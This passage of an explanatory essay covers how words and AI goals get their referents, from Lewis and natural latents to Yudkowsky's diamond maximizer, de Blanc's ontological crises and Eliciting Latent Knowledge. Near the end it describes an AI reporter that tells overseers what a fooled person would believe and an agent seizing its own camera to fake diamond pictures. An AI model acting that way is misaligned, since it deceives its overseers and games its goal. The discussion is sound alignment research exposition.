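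Williams describes a stranger rival interpretation, which makes nearly everything we say true. It relies on a strengthened form of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which Quine had also used. If we can state a consistent theory in finitely many axioms, we can reinterpret its predicates so that it is true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we can define the new extensions in arithmetic. The length of these definitions depends on the theory, for example on how many axioms it has, whereas the length of the particle definition of "flower" depends on how flowers are made, since there are many levels of structure between quarks and petals.

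We can imagine a series of worlds where people have the same everyday beliefs, but the structure between the smallest particles and flowers gets more and more complicated. The particle definitions grow while the arithmetical ones stay the same, so at some point the arithmetical interpretation becomes simpler, and it fits the beliefs at least as well. "Flower" would then refer to certain numbers. As Williams says, reference in such a world would be determinate but wrong. Nobody knows whether our world is complicated enough for this, but it is hard to believe that what "flower" refers to could depend on how many levels there are below the atom.

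A causal constraint would exclude numbers, which don't cause anything. Lewis couldn't easily use it, because he had made causation part of the theory that the interpretation has to make true. Someone who accepts both constraints is in a better position. But small wet lumps do cause people to say "flower", since many of them are flowers, so causation wouldn't exclude that candidate as easily.

### Other measures of naturalness

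The idea that some referents are better than others doesn't depend on measuring them by the length of their definitions in particle terms. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that natural properties can come from any science, including biology and psychology, not only fundamental physics. If being a flower is natural because botanists can use it to explain and predict a great deal, the length of its definition doesn't matter. Being a small wet lump isn't natural in this sense, because such lumps have little in common beyond what defines them.

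This seems to be the right kind of repair, but the demon then needs to know which macro-level properties are natural. Either this is a further fact that we must add to the microphysical description, or it follows from the particles and we need a test for it. Dennett's test for real patterns might work, since describing a garden in terms of flowers makes it much easier to predict than describing it in terms of small wet lumps. But some candidates would still tie, probably including rabbits and rabbit stages, because anyone who can predict where the rabbit will be can predict where its stages will be.

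Philosophers also disagree about whether Lewis himself believed in reference magnetism. In *Against magnetism* (2014), Schwarz argues that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed it, and that Lewis's own account of language gives good reasons against it. In a later post, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz adds that the view gives sensible results only for languages that can express a great deal, and only if we hold fixed the meanings of logical words and the rules for combining words into sentences. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with Schwarz about Lewis, saying that Lewis's earlier work explained how whole sentences get their truth conditions but not how single words get their referents, and that the 1984 paper fills this gap.

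The paper gives some support to both sides. Lewis warns at the start that he is following Putnam in discussing language, and that it would be better to begin with what people believe and want. But he thought this would only move the problem, because thoughts need determinate contents just as words do. He later says he is "inclined to favour" the constraint, which is hard to read as mere exposition.

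Williams's later account, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), begins with thought. At the lowest level, states involved in perception and action represent things because of their biological functions. The correct interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires is then the one that makes her most reasonable, given what she perceives and does. Words get their meanings last, through conventions that connect them with beliefs. Naturalness enters through the standards of good reasoning. Someone who has seen several rabbits eat clover expects the next one to eat clover too. This is reasonable if her concept stands for rabbits, but not if it stands for a mixture of rabbits and cherries. Once her thoughts have contents, we can use the concepts she already has to judge how simple an interpretation of her words is, instead of relying on the length of a definition in terms of quarks.

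On this account, the demon would have to know what counts as reasonable as well as where the particles are. That adds a lot to a physical description, though perhaps the demon could work it out by reasoning alone. Even then, it isn't clear that this knowledge would settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to rabbit stages, since it is reasonable to expect either a rabbit or a further stage of the same rabbit to appear on the other side of the hedge.

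## Temperature in a gas: when two models must share a variable

Quine argued that two people could agree about every observation while their theories referred to different things. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from his argument and ask when two people who agree about the data must share a concept. They point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so something must rule out nearly all the possible referents before they hear it.

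Suppose Alice and Bob are studying a sealed box of gas. X₁ is the state of all the particles in a small region at the left end, and X₂ is the same for the right end. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but each explains the data with a different latent variable, a quantity they don't observe directly. Alice uses temperature, while Bob's variable could come from physics nobody on Earth has thought of. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers.

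### Mediation and redundancy

A variable Λ mediates between the two ends if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

This is the formula for a Markov blanket, with Λ in place of the boundary. For example, early rolls of a loaded die help us predict later ones only because they are evidence of how the die is loaded. Once we know how it is loaded, the early rolls don't help any further.

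Λ is redundant if each end determines it without the other, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bike's colour in a photograph, which we can tell from any small patch of the bike. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions, and few of the variables we could use to describe the gas do.

| Variable | Mediates between the ends? | Redundant? |
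|---|---|---|
| Temperature | yes | nearly, after rounding |
| Whether the gas is hotter than 300 K | no | nearly |
| The complete state of the left end | yes | no |
| Temperature together with the result of a coin toss | yes | no |

The complete state of the left end mediates trivially, because someone who already knows it learns nothing more about the right end by looking at the left end again.

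### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if M mediates and R is redundant, then R is a function of M. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly.

1. R is redundant, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix any value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they have just one possible value.
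4. So each value of M leaves only one possible value of R.

Wentworth and Lorell require both Alice's and Bob's variables to mediate, since each is supposed to explain why the two ends are correlated. If Alice's variable is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, including the complete state of the left end (X₁) or of the right end (X₂). If Alice's variable is a function of every mediator he could choose, it is a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. Readers noted in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* that this argument has to assume that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, such as 7, which anyone can calculate from anything.

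So when the two agree on predictions and both use mediators, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

The theorem also holds approximately. Let H(R | M) be the average number of bits someone who knows M still needs in order to specify R, and let I(X₁; X₂ | M) be the number of bits that the two ends still share once we know M. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof using these quantities, and the bound is

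H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

If the three terms on the right are small, M comes close to determining R.

### Reading the temperature from one end of the box

For the gas, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally. They expect chaotic motion to make well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium approximately independent given the temperature, and they say one chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Chunks that touch are less independent, because their particles collide. We also have to assume that Alice and Bob know how much gas is in the box. If they don't, the density at one end is evidence about the density at the other, and temperature alone doesn't mediate.

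We can work out how precise the estimate is. In an ideal gas at temperature T, the particles' average kinetic energy is 3kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. So if N particles have total kinetic energy E, the natural estimate of the temperature is 2E/(3Nk). E is a sum of 3N independent terms, one for each particle's motion in each of three directions, and each term has mean kT/2 and variance (kT)²/2. The standard deviation of E is therefore kT√(3N/2), which gives the estimate a relative error of

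√(2/(3N)).

For 100 particles this is about 8 per cent, or 24 degrees at 300 K. For 10²⁰ particles, about the number of molecules in four cubic centimetres of air, it is about 1 part in 10 billion, or 24 billionths of a degree.

Even that doesn't make the temperature redundant if we treat it as a real number with infinitely many decimal places. The estimates from the two ends will differ after seven or eight decimal places, and neither end determines the remaining digits. So we have to round the temperature before the redundancy condition can apply. If we round to the nearest thousandth of a degree, the rounded estimates differ only when the temperature is extremely close to the boundary between two rounded values.

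But rounding makes the temperature a worse mediator. Someone who knows it only to the nearest thousandth of a degree can work out the next few decimal places from the left end and use them to predict the right end. Suppose Alice and Bob know beforehand only that the temperature is within 50 degrees of 300 K, and that each chunk has 10²⁰ particles. The two chunks then share about 29 bits of information, and the errors are roughly as follows.

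| Temperature rounded to the nearest | Uncertainty about it given one chunk | Information the chunks still share given it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 K | 0.00006 bits | 13 bits |
| 0.0000001 K | 0.6 bits | 0.3 bits |

Larger chunks allow finer rounding but don't remove this trade-off, because both errors depend on the size of the rounding step relative to the error of the estimate. The gas therefore has only an approximate natural latent, however large it is, but the approximation is good. If Bob's variable mediates perfectly, the inequality implies that someone who knew Bob's variable would be missing little more than one of the 30 bits in Alice's temperature, even with the finer rounding.

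### Two batches of coin flips

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and finds the median, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Each median just shows which side came up more often.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the mediation error is zero. Let R be the median of the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R on average. We should expect about this much, because we can estimate the bias from 1,000 flips to within about 0.03. The second batch therefore leaves real doubt about R only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit.

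Wentworth and Lorell use 0.058 bits for both redundancy terms and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of those terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits, a step they leave as an exercise. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is fairly close here.

The median is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because the two batches share nearly four bits of information and the median supplies at most one. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) gives a similar example with two batches of 200 flips, using the first binary digit of the bias, which shows whether the bias is above one half. The example is meant to show that this digit is a natural latent, since we can nearly always guess it from either batch. But once we know the digit, the batches still share well over a bit, so it fails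 to mediate, just as the temperature to the nearest thousandth of a degree does.

### When there is nothing to share

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time, and match 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so any quantity that we could always read from either coin must be the same for heads and tails, which makes it a constant. A constant doesn't mediate between the coins, because they are correlated. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity on which they always agree.

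Harwood describes two fallbacks in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. One is a constant, whose error is the information the coins share, here 0.53 bits. The other is a copy of one coin, whose error is our uncertainty about that coin once we have seen the other, here 0.47 bits. Each coin contains only one bit, so both errors are about half of that, and neither fallback is a good approximation.

Unrounded temperature meets a weaker version of the redundancy condition. Once we have observed one end of the box, observing the other end doubles the number of particles, which reduces the error in our temperature estimate by a factor of √2 and adds only half a bit of information. Wentworth and Lorell call such variables stochastic natural latents. If each part of the system determines the variable, they call it a deterministic natural latent. A temperature combined with an irrelevant coin toss also counts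 as a stochastic natural latent, which is one reason they prefer deterministic ones.

The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* conjectured that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a fairly good deterministic one. One reader illustrated this with a bathroom mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Neither shows the exact temperature, but if the mirror fogs at the same temperatures that give us goose pimples, either one shows which side of that threshold we are on. Another reader pointed out that the example fails if the two thresholds differ.

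Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the post's claimed proof before finding a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026), Lorell announced a new proof, which he had produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. It shows that, for two parts with finitely many possible states, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent.

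With that constant, a stochastic latent whose errors total 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with errors of up to 18 bits, a bound that is often useless. Readers have since reduced the constant to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to about one bit, and extended the result to more than two parts. The constant can't be lower than about 1.95. Lorell says the proof is too ugly to write out in prose, so for now it gives little idea of why the result is true.

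### How closely the predictions must agree

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can go wrong if they don't. In its example, X₁ is a random million-bit message sent into a channel, and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies the message perfectly. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

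Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart on a standard measure, because that much evidence would persuade either of them to adopt the other's view. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is a constant, so their natural latents differ by a million bits.

This rules out the theorem Wentworth and Lorell wanted, though Alice and Bob hardly agree in any ordinary sense. Alice expects the first hundred bits to match and Bob doesn't, so a single transmission would settle their dispute. One commenter thought realistic agents would keep the two hypotheses separate and find a latent for each. The post also describes a way to construct latents for which some bound holds, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

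In the discussion of the 2025 paper, a reader hoped Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would cover a superintelligence that predicts some part of the world only slightly better than people do. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but they say a different version allows approximate agreement. That version is based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis.

### A dog, atom by atom

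Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into parts, because the division can determine whether a natural latent exists. A thousand rolls of a loaded die are enough to estimate its bias well, but a single roll isn't. So the bias is approximately redundant if the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500, but not if each roll is a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this because it usually makes the errors much smaller.

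The choice of chunks hardly matters for temperature, but it matters more for most macro-level objects. A commenter on *Natural latents the concepts* observed that we can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, since an atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. We might be able to tell from a large chunk of the animal or a piece of DNA. In a precisely engineered tiny machine, perhaps we couldn't tell from any small part what the whole is doing.

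The reply was that this is an open problem. Requiring only that someone can recognise the dog from all of its atoms but one, whichever one we leave out, is much too weak, because we can still recognise a dog with far more atoms missing. Perhaps a random 2 per cent of the atoms should be enough. But one can encode a message so that any 2 per cent of a large set of variables reveals it, while any smaller number reveals nothing. The condition would need some further limit, perhaps on how much information each variable can contain.

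Another commenter there thought the approach was circular, since we seem to need the concept of a dog to choose what to compare. The respondent compared this with programs that sort data into clusters. Such a program uses a cluster's centre to determine which points belong to it, and uses those points to determine the centre. These definitions refer to each other, but together they usually allow only a few solutions. This seems to answer the circularity objection, but someone still has to choose which properties of the animals to measure, which the respondent acknowledged is a separate problem.

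Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with part of the difficulty by allowing many latent variables, each contributing to a different set of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives the example of 36 points on a plane that form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups. A good model has one variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shared shape. This works well here because even a single point shows roughly where its cluster is.

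If two models are perfect in Eisenstat's sense, each variable in one is a function of the variables in the other that contribute to all the same observations, and possibly to others. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about two natural latents is the special case with a single variable shared by all the observations. The extra structure would suit concepts like *dog* and *mammal* better than a single variable. But as *Condensation and relevance* explains, both theories assume that the two agents already agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

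### Variables that predict their own future

We could instead select large-scale variables by whether we can predict and control them without knowing the small-scale details. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) develops this idea by comparing nature to computers. A programmer can predict and control what a program does without knowing anything about the electrons in the chip.

A large-scale variable Z has informational closure if the small-scale state X is no help in predicting Z's future once we know Z itself. For one step of time, with Z′ as the next value of Z, this is

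P(Z′ | Z, X) = P(Z′ | Z).

Causal closure, the corresponding condition for control, means that someone can steer the system by setting large-scale variables, whatever the small-scale details are. Rosas and colleagues define computational closure using an idealised machine for predicting the system. The review *Emergence* (2025) reports their result that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both are stricter than computational closure.

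The glider meets the informational condition while it is alone on the board, because its position and phase determine its next position and phase without consulting the cells. The temperature of a perfectly insulated gas at equilibrium also meets the condition, because the temperature stays the same. The two approaches agree about quantities that last like this. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems that conserve some component and scramble everything else over time. They expect the conserved component to be an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one.

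The two criteria give different answers in other cases. A computer game may store a player's score in just one place in memory. We can predict the next score from the current score and the rest of the game's state, without knowing what the electrons are doing, but the score isn't redundant across the parts of the chip because we can't read it from any other part. In a room with an open window, we can read the air temperature at noon from any corner, but predicting the midnight temperature may require small details of the weather that the noon temperature doesn't capture.

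Closure helps with the problem of multiple realization, in which one higher-level kind has an open-ended list of physical bases. Rosas and colleagues ask when we can reasonably say that two organisms of the same species run the same software. If the large-scale states of two systems follow the same rules and are shielded from the small-scale details, we have a reason to put both systems on the list without comparing their particles. That would cover the chip and the vast Life board that make the same chess moves.

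But closure alone selects far too many descriptions. A constant's future value can be predicted perfectly from its present one, and in a deterministic world the same is true of the complete microphysical state. A theory of closure needs a further reason to prefer the levels in between, such as the savings in description and computation that Dennett points to.

### The same information under different names

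Suppose Alice's temperature is a natural latent and Bob's variable is the complete state of the left end of the box. The theorem guarantees that Alice's temperature is a function of Bob's variable, and Bob could calculate it by adding up the particles' energies. But this doesn't mean that he has ever done so, or that any of his words refers to temperature. The same is true of the demon, who knows where every particle is.

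Even if both variables are natural latents, the theorem guarantees only that they contain the same information. In a sealed box of fixed size with a known amount of gas, pressure is proportional to temperature, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other, and pressure is as good a natural latent as temperature. If Bob has a word for one of these quantities, Alice can't tell from the box's data whether to translate it as "temperature" or "pressure". She could find out by changing the size of the box, since that changes the ratio of pressure to temperature. But no experiment of this kind can distinguish a rabbit from its present stage, or a glider's five live cells from its block of nine, and closure can't distinguish them either.

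A natural latent also doesn't have to be something we would want to name. One example in *Natural latents the concepts* is a set of arbitrary green lines that appears in two paintings because one artist copied the other. A commenter took this to show that natural latents don't capture the intuitive idea of a natural concept. Another replied that only the choice of paintings is arbitrary, and that if a whole movement of artists had copied the lines, it would be worth having a concept for them. On that view, whether a natural latent is worth naming depends on how widely it recurs and what people can do with it.

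Wentworth and Lorell accept that people who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. Their theorem limits the choices. If Bob's word stands for a natural latent of the two ends of the box, it can't stand for something unrelated to Alice's temperature, the way "cat" stood for cherries in Putnam's example. Wentworth and Lorell also hope the theorem will help scientists whose theories may be replaced. If a later theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and explains all the dependence between them, a natural latent of the old theory will be a function of the variables in the new one.

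## Diamond: a kind defined in a physical theory that is later replaced

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee holds when an old theory and its replacement make the same predictions. But scientists usually replace a theory because some of its predictions were wrong. A word that got its meaning from the old theory may then refer to two things in the new one, or to nothing.

### What Newton meant by "mass"

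Newton treated mass as one quantity, but in relativity two quantities share its job. Rest mass, m₀, which philosophers also call proper mass, is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass, m, is the body's total energy divided by c², and it grows with the body's speed v:

m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²).

A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at 60 per cent of the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, its rest mass and relativistic mass differ by only 5 micrograms, which is too little for Newton to have measured.

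Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also held that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. Field argued that there is no fact about which one Newton meant, and that the word partially referred to both. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a less sweeping kind of indeterminacy than Putnam's, since it affects only some words and leaves each with only a few possible referents.

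On Field's account, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both, as with supervaluation for the cat with loose hairs.

| Sentence | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | true | false | neither |
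| Momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | false | false | false |

This lets us say that Newton's mechanics as a whole was false, although neither of these two principles was false by itself.

In *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, Norton (2010) argues that "mass" kept the same referent when relativity replaced Newton's theory, against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who held that its referent changed. Norton compares the case to weighing a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each. If they weigh 51 grams together, we conclude that there are ten, because there can't be 10.2 coins. Similarly, a slightly mistaken theory can still pick out the right quantity if there isn't another one nearby. Both theories give the Moon the same mass to within a tiny error, and Norton takes both to be about the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration.

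This is a good reply to Kuhn, but it works less well against Field, whose two candidates are very close together. We can't use resistance to acceleration to choose between them either. In relativity, the body moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light resists a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kg, and a push along its path as if it were 1.95 kg. Norton could answer that relativistic mass is just energy under another name, so only rest mass should be called "mass". Most physicists now use the word that way, but it is doubtful that their usage shows what Newton meant.

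Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, explains why this doesn't happen to every scientific word. On his view, a theoretical term refers to whatever plays a certain role. For example, we might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, which come in a different species for each element and combine in simple whole-number ratios. Nobody decided whether the definition also includes having a nucleus, but this is harmless because the same things fit it either way.

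"Mass" is one of Papineau's exceptions, since rest mass and relativistic mass both fit Newton's definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter. He thinks there is generally no objective reason to refine such a term one way rather than another. Physicists once believed that electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, were both fluids. Neither is, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects that such choices depend on whether the scientists responsible want to continue a tradition or break with it.

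### A program that makes diamonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), asked this question about a program's goal rather than scientists' words. His diamond maximizer is an imaginary program with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, explains that he chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

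Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Each atom is a basic item in the program's model, with a number for its element and a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is number 6. The goal is a function that counts the items numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other items numbered 6.

Then the program finds that a model with nuclei and electrons predicts its experiments much better. Nothing in the new model has the number 6, so the old function returns zero for every possible future. The program now rates all plans equally, including plans to burn every diamond on Earth.

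Arbital describes a stranger outcome if the programmers have allowed only models made of classical atoms. The simplest such model that fits the quantum experiments contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the program's camera. The program would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what the program would do in our actual universe.

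AIXI, a theoretical agent, takes the opposite approach and considers every computable hypothesis about its sensory input. Such a hypothesis can be any program that predicts the camera's signal, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. We could replace the goal with one about the signal itself, such as receiving pictures of diamonds, but AIXI could meet that goal by taking control of its camera and showing it pictures.

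When the theory changes from atoms to nuclei, people easily decide that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and they go on valuing diamonds as before. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a formula for it. The problem could also arise without new physics, if the program finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

The programmers could tell the program to search each new model for a structure instead of a label. It would look for things made of six of one component, six of another and six of a third, each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. This is much like Papineau's account of theoretical terms, and it works if the programmers correctly guess what the structure will look like in a model they haven't seen. They could also define diamonds as the causes of certain labelled photographs. That brings back the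 difficulty with rabbits and rabbit stages, because the surface of the stone, the lamp and the photographer also cause the photographs.

A commenter on the entry objected that the whole problem comes from writing the definition by hand. If the program learned from its observations what a word refers to, it could use the same method to find the referent under a new physical theory. The commenter thought that picking out valuable things directly in a fixed model was an obvious dead end, even for diamonds. The objection seems right, and learning from observations is closer to how people learn words, but the difficulty is then getting the learning method to generalise as the programmers intended.

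### Counting carbon-13 and carbon-14

A program that finds the six-proton nuclei still needs a rule for which isotopes count. Carbon-12 has six neutrons, carbon-13 seven and carbon-14 eight, and all three form the same chemical bonds. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, so about 10²⁰ of the roughly 10²² carbon atoms in a one-carat diamond are carbon-13. Carbon-14 is rare and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

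If six protons are enough to make an atom carbon, all three isotopes count. If a carbon atom must also have six neutrons, an atom in a diamond counts only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. The probability of this is about 0.989⁵, or 0.95, so an ordinary diamond loses around 5 per cent of its score. A program using the narrow rule would have a reason to take existing diamonds apart and remove the carbon-13. The two rules were equivalent in the old model, which had only one sort of carbon.

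The microphysical description includes every neutron, but as with heavy water, we can't tell from it which rule the old word followed. According to Arbital, which discusses carbon-14, the answer depends on values. It compares this case to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone we should care about a lot. People formed that concept by thinking about whole human minds. Once we describe minds by their parts, such as a frontal cortex of a certain size or the capacity for empathy, any new definition in those terms will include chimpanzees or exclude them. We would have to choose between such definitions even if we knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain.

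Diamonds are simpler, but here too the answer can depend on what someone wants them for. A jeweller has no reason to care how many neutrons the carbon atoms contain, but an engineer who uses diamond to cool electronics might, because nearly pure carbon-12 diamond conducts heat about 50 per cent better at room temperature than natural diamond.

Arbital suggests that the program carry its goal over to the clear cases, including at least carbon-12, and ask its programmers about the doubtful ones. This is sensible, but if the program's definition of a programmer also refers to carbon atoms as basic, the program must solve the same problem before it can identify its programmers.

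### A corridor with an extra cell

We can try to calculate the translation in a very small world, as de Blanc (2011) did in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the model in which its goal was defined and the goal may no longer be well defined.

His agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

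"The right end" and "the fourth cell from the left" referred to the same place before the discovery but now refer to different places, just as rest mass and relativistic mass turned out to be different quantities. De Blanc thinks the right end is the more plausible goal and that the fourth cell is possible but a bit of a stretch.

He looks for a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by averaging the old utility function U, which measures how good each old state is, over those probabilities. He also uses a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which needn't be an exact inverse.

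A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. Let T₀ˣ be the matrix of probabilities for what happens in the old model after action x, and let T₁ˣ be the same for the new model. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of x there and translate the answer back. This should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ.

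The reverse should hold too, and the two models should agree about what the agent will see. A program starts with random maps and changes them little by little to reduce the total mismatch. (De Blanc measures it by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

His best map out of ten runs, slightly rounded, was as follows. The last column shows what the same map would do in the second cell from the left with a different goal.

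| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map gives the intuitive answer for the right end, which the agent can see, but is less satisfactory for the second cell. An agent with that goal would be indifferent between standing in new cell 3 and tossing a coin to choose between cells 2 and 4. But the agent knows exactly where cell 3 is, so the probability of one half reflects the old model's lack of a matching cell rather than any uncertainty.

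De Blanc points out that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. That is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell maps back to itself only 28 per cent of the time. The search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

Some cases have no unique answer even if the search is perfect. Suppose the agent lives in a ring of four rooms that look exactly alike, and can step clockwise or anticlockwise. Its new model is also a ring of four rooms. Matching room 1 with new room 1 and continuing round the ring gives a perfect score, but so does starting from new room 2, 3 or 4. A goal of being in room 1 could therefore become a goal of being in new room 1, 2, 3 or 4. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on their labels,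 so his method can't break this tie. This is a small instance of Putnam's permutation argument. The agent could break the tie if it remembered which room it was in when it changed models, but the mismatch score doesn't include that information.

For diamonds, a map of this kind would presumably send carbon-12 and carbon-13 to the old carbon atom, since both bond as the old model predicts. Carbon-14 fits a little less well, because no atom in the old model turns into nitrogen. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models, so nobody could run this calculation on a realistic model of physics.

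### Two reporters for one vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, treats the translation as something a program might learn from examples. It describes a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system called the predictor receives video from the vault's camera and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Its internal state may contain much that the video does not show. The designers therefore train a second system, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

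The intended reporter is a direct translator, which finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out from the same state what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
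|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | a diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | an empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | a diamond | yes | no | yes |

The first two rows can't distinguish the reporters, however many examples the designers collect. The third row could, but only if someone knows the right answer. If the person labelling the data is fooled and writes "yes", that example favours the human simulator.

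Better labels help only up to a point. If experts with more cameras label the data, training can produce a reporter that simulates those experts and fails only when they would be fooled. Favouring simpler reporters may not help when the predictor's model is very unlike ours, because translating it may be more complicated than predicting what a person would say. Favouring faster reporters has a similar weakness, since we don't know that translating is faster than predicting what a person would say.

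This resembles Quine's problem, because two interpretations of "the diamond is in the vault" fit all the available evidence. However, Quine's rival translations were supposed to fit every possible fact, whereas the two reporters disagree in the third row, where the diamond is gone. So there is a right answer, but the training data may not contain it. Evidence from trained networks bears on which kind of reporter real training favours.

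### Extending the labels one case at a time

There is an argument that no automatic method could both find the translator from a limited set of easy examples and guarantee that its answers were safe.

1. Suppose we have such a method. The reporter it finds never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy examples.
2. That "yes" must be correct, so we can add the new case to the examples, train another predictor and apply the method again.
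3. If we can always do this, the process has no stopping point short of answering every case correctly.
4. A limited set of easy examples would then determine how to apply "the diamond is in the vault" everywhere, even in situations that would make people revise their concepts.
5. How people revise a concept depends on what they want it for, and the examples contain no information about that.

The conclusion is that no method can give both guarantees. The argument is informal, and its defenders accept that they haven't proved an impossibility.

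The third step attracted the most criticism because it assumes that there will always be another predictor whose internal state contains what the method needs. A method could also keep improving forever without getting very far. For example, it might learn to handle videos with one blank second at the end, then two, then three, but never handle the case of the picture in front of the camera.

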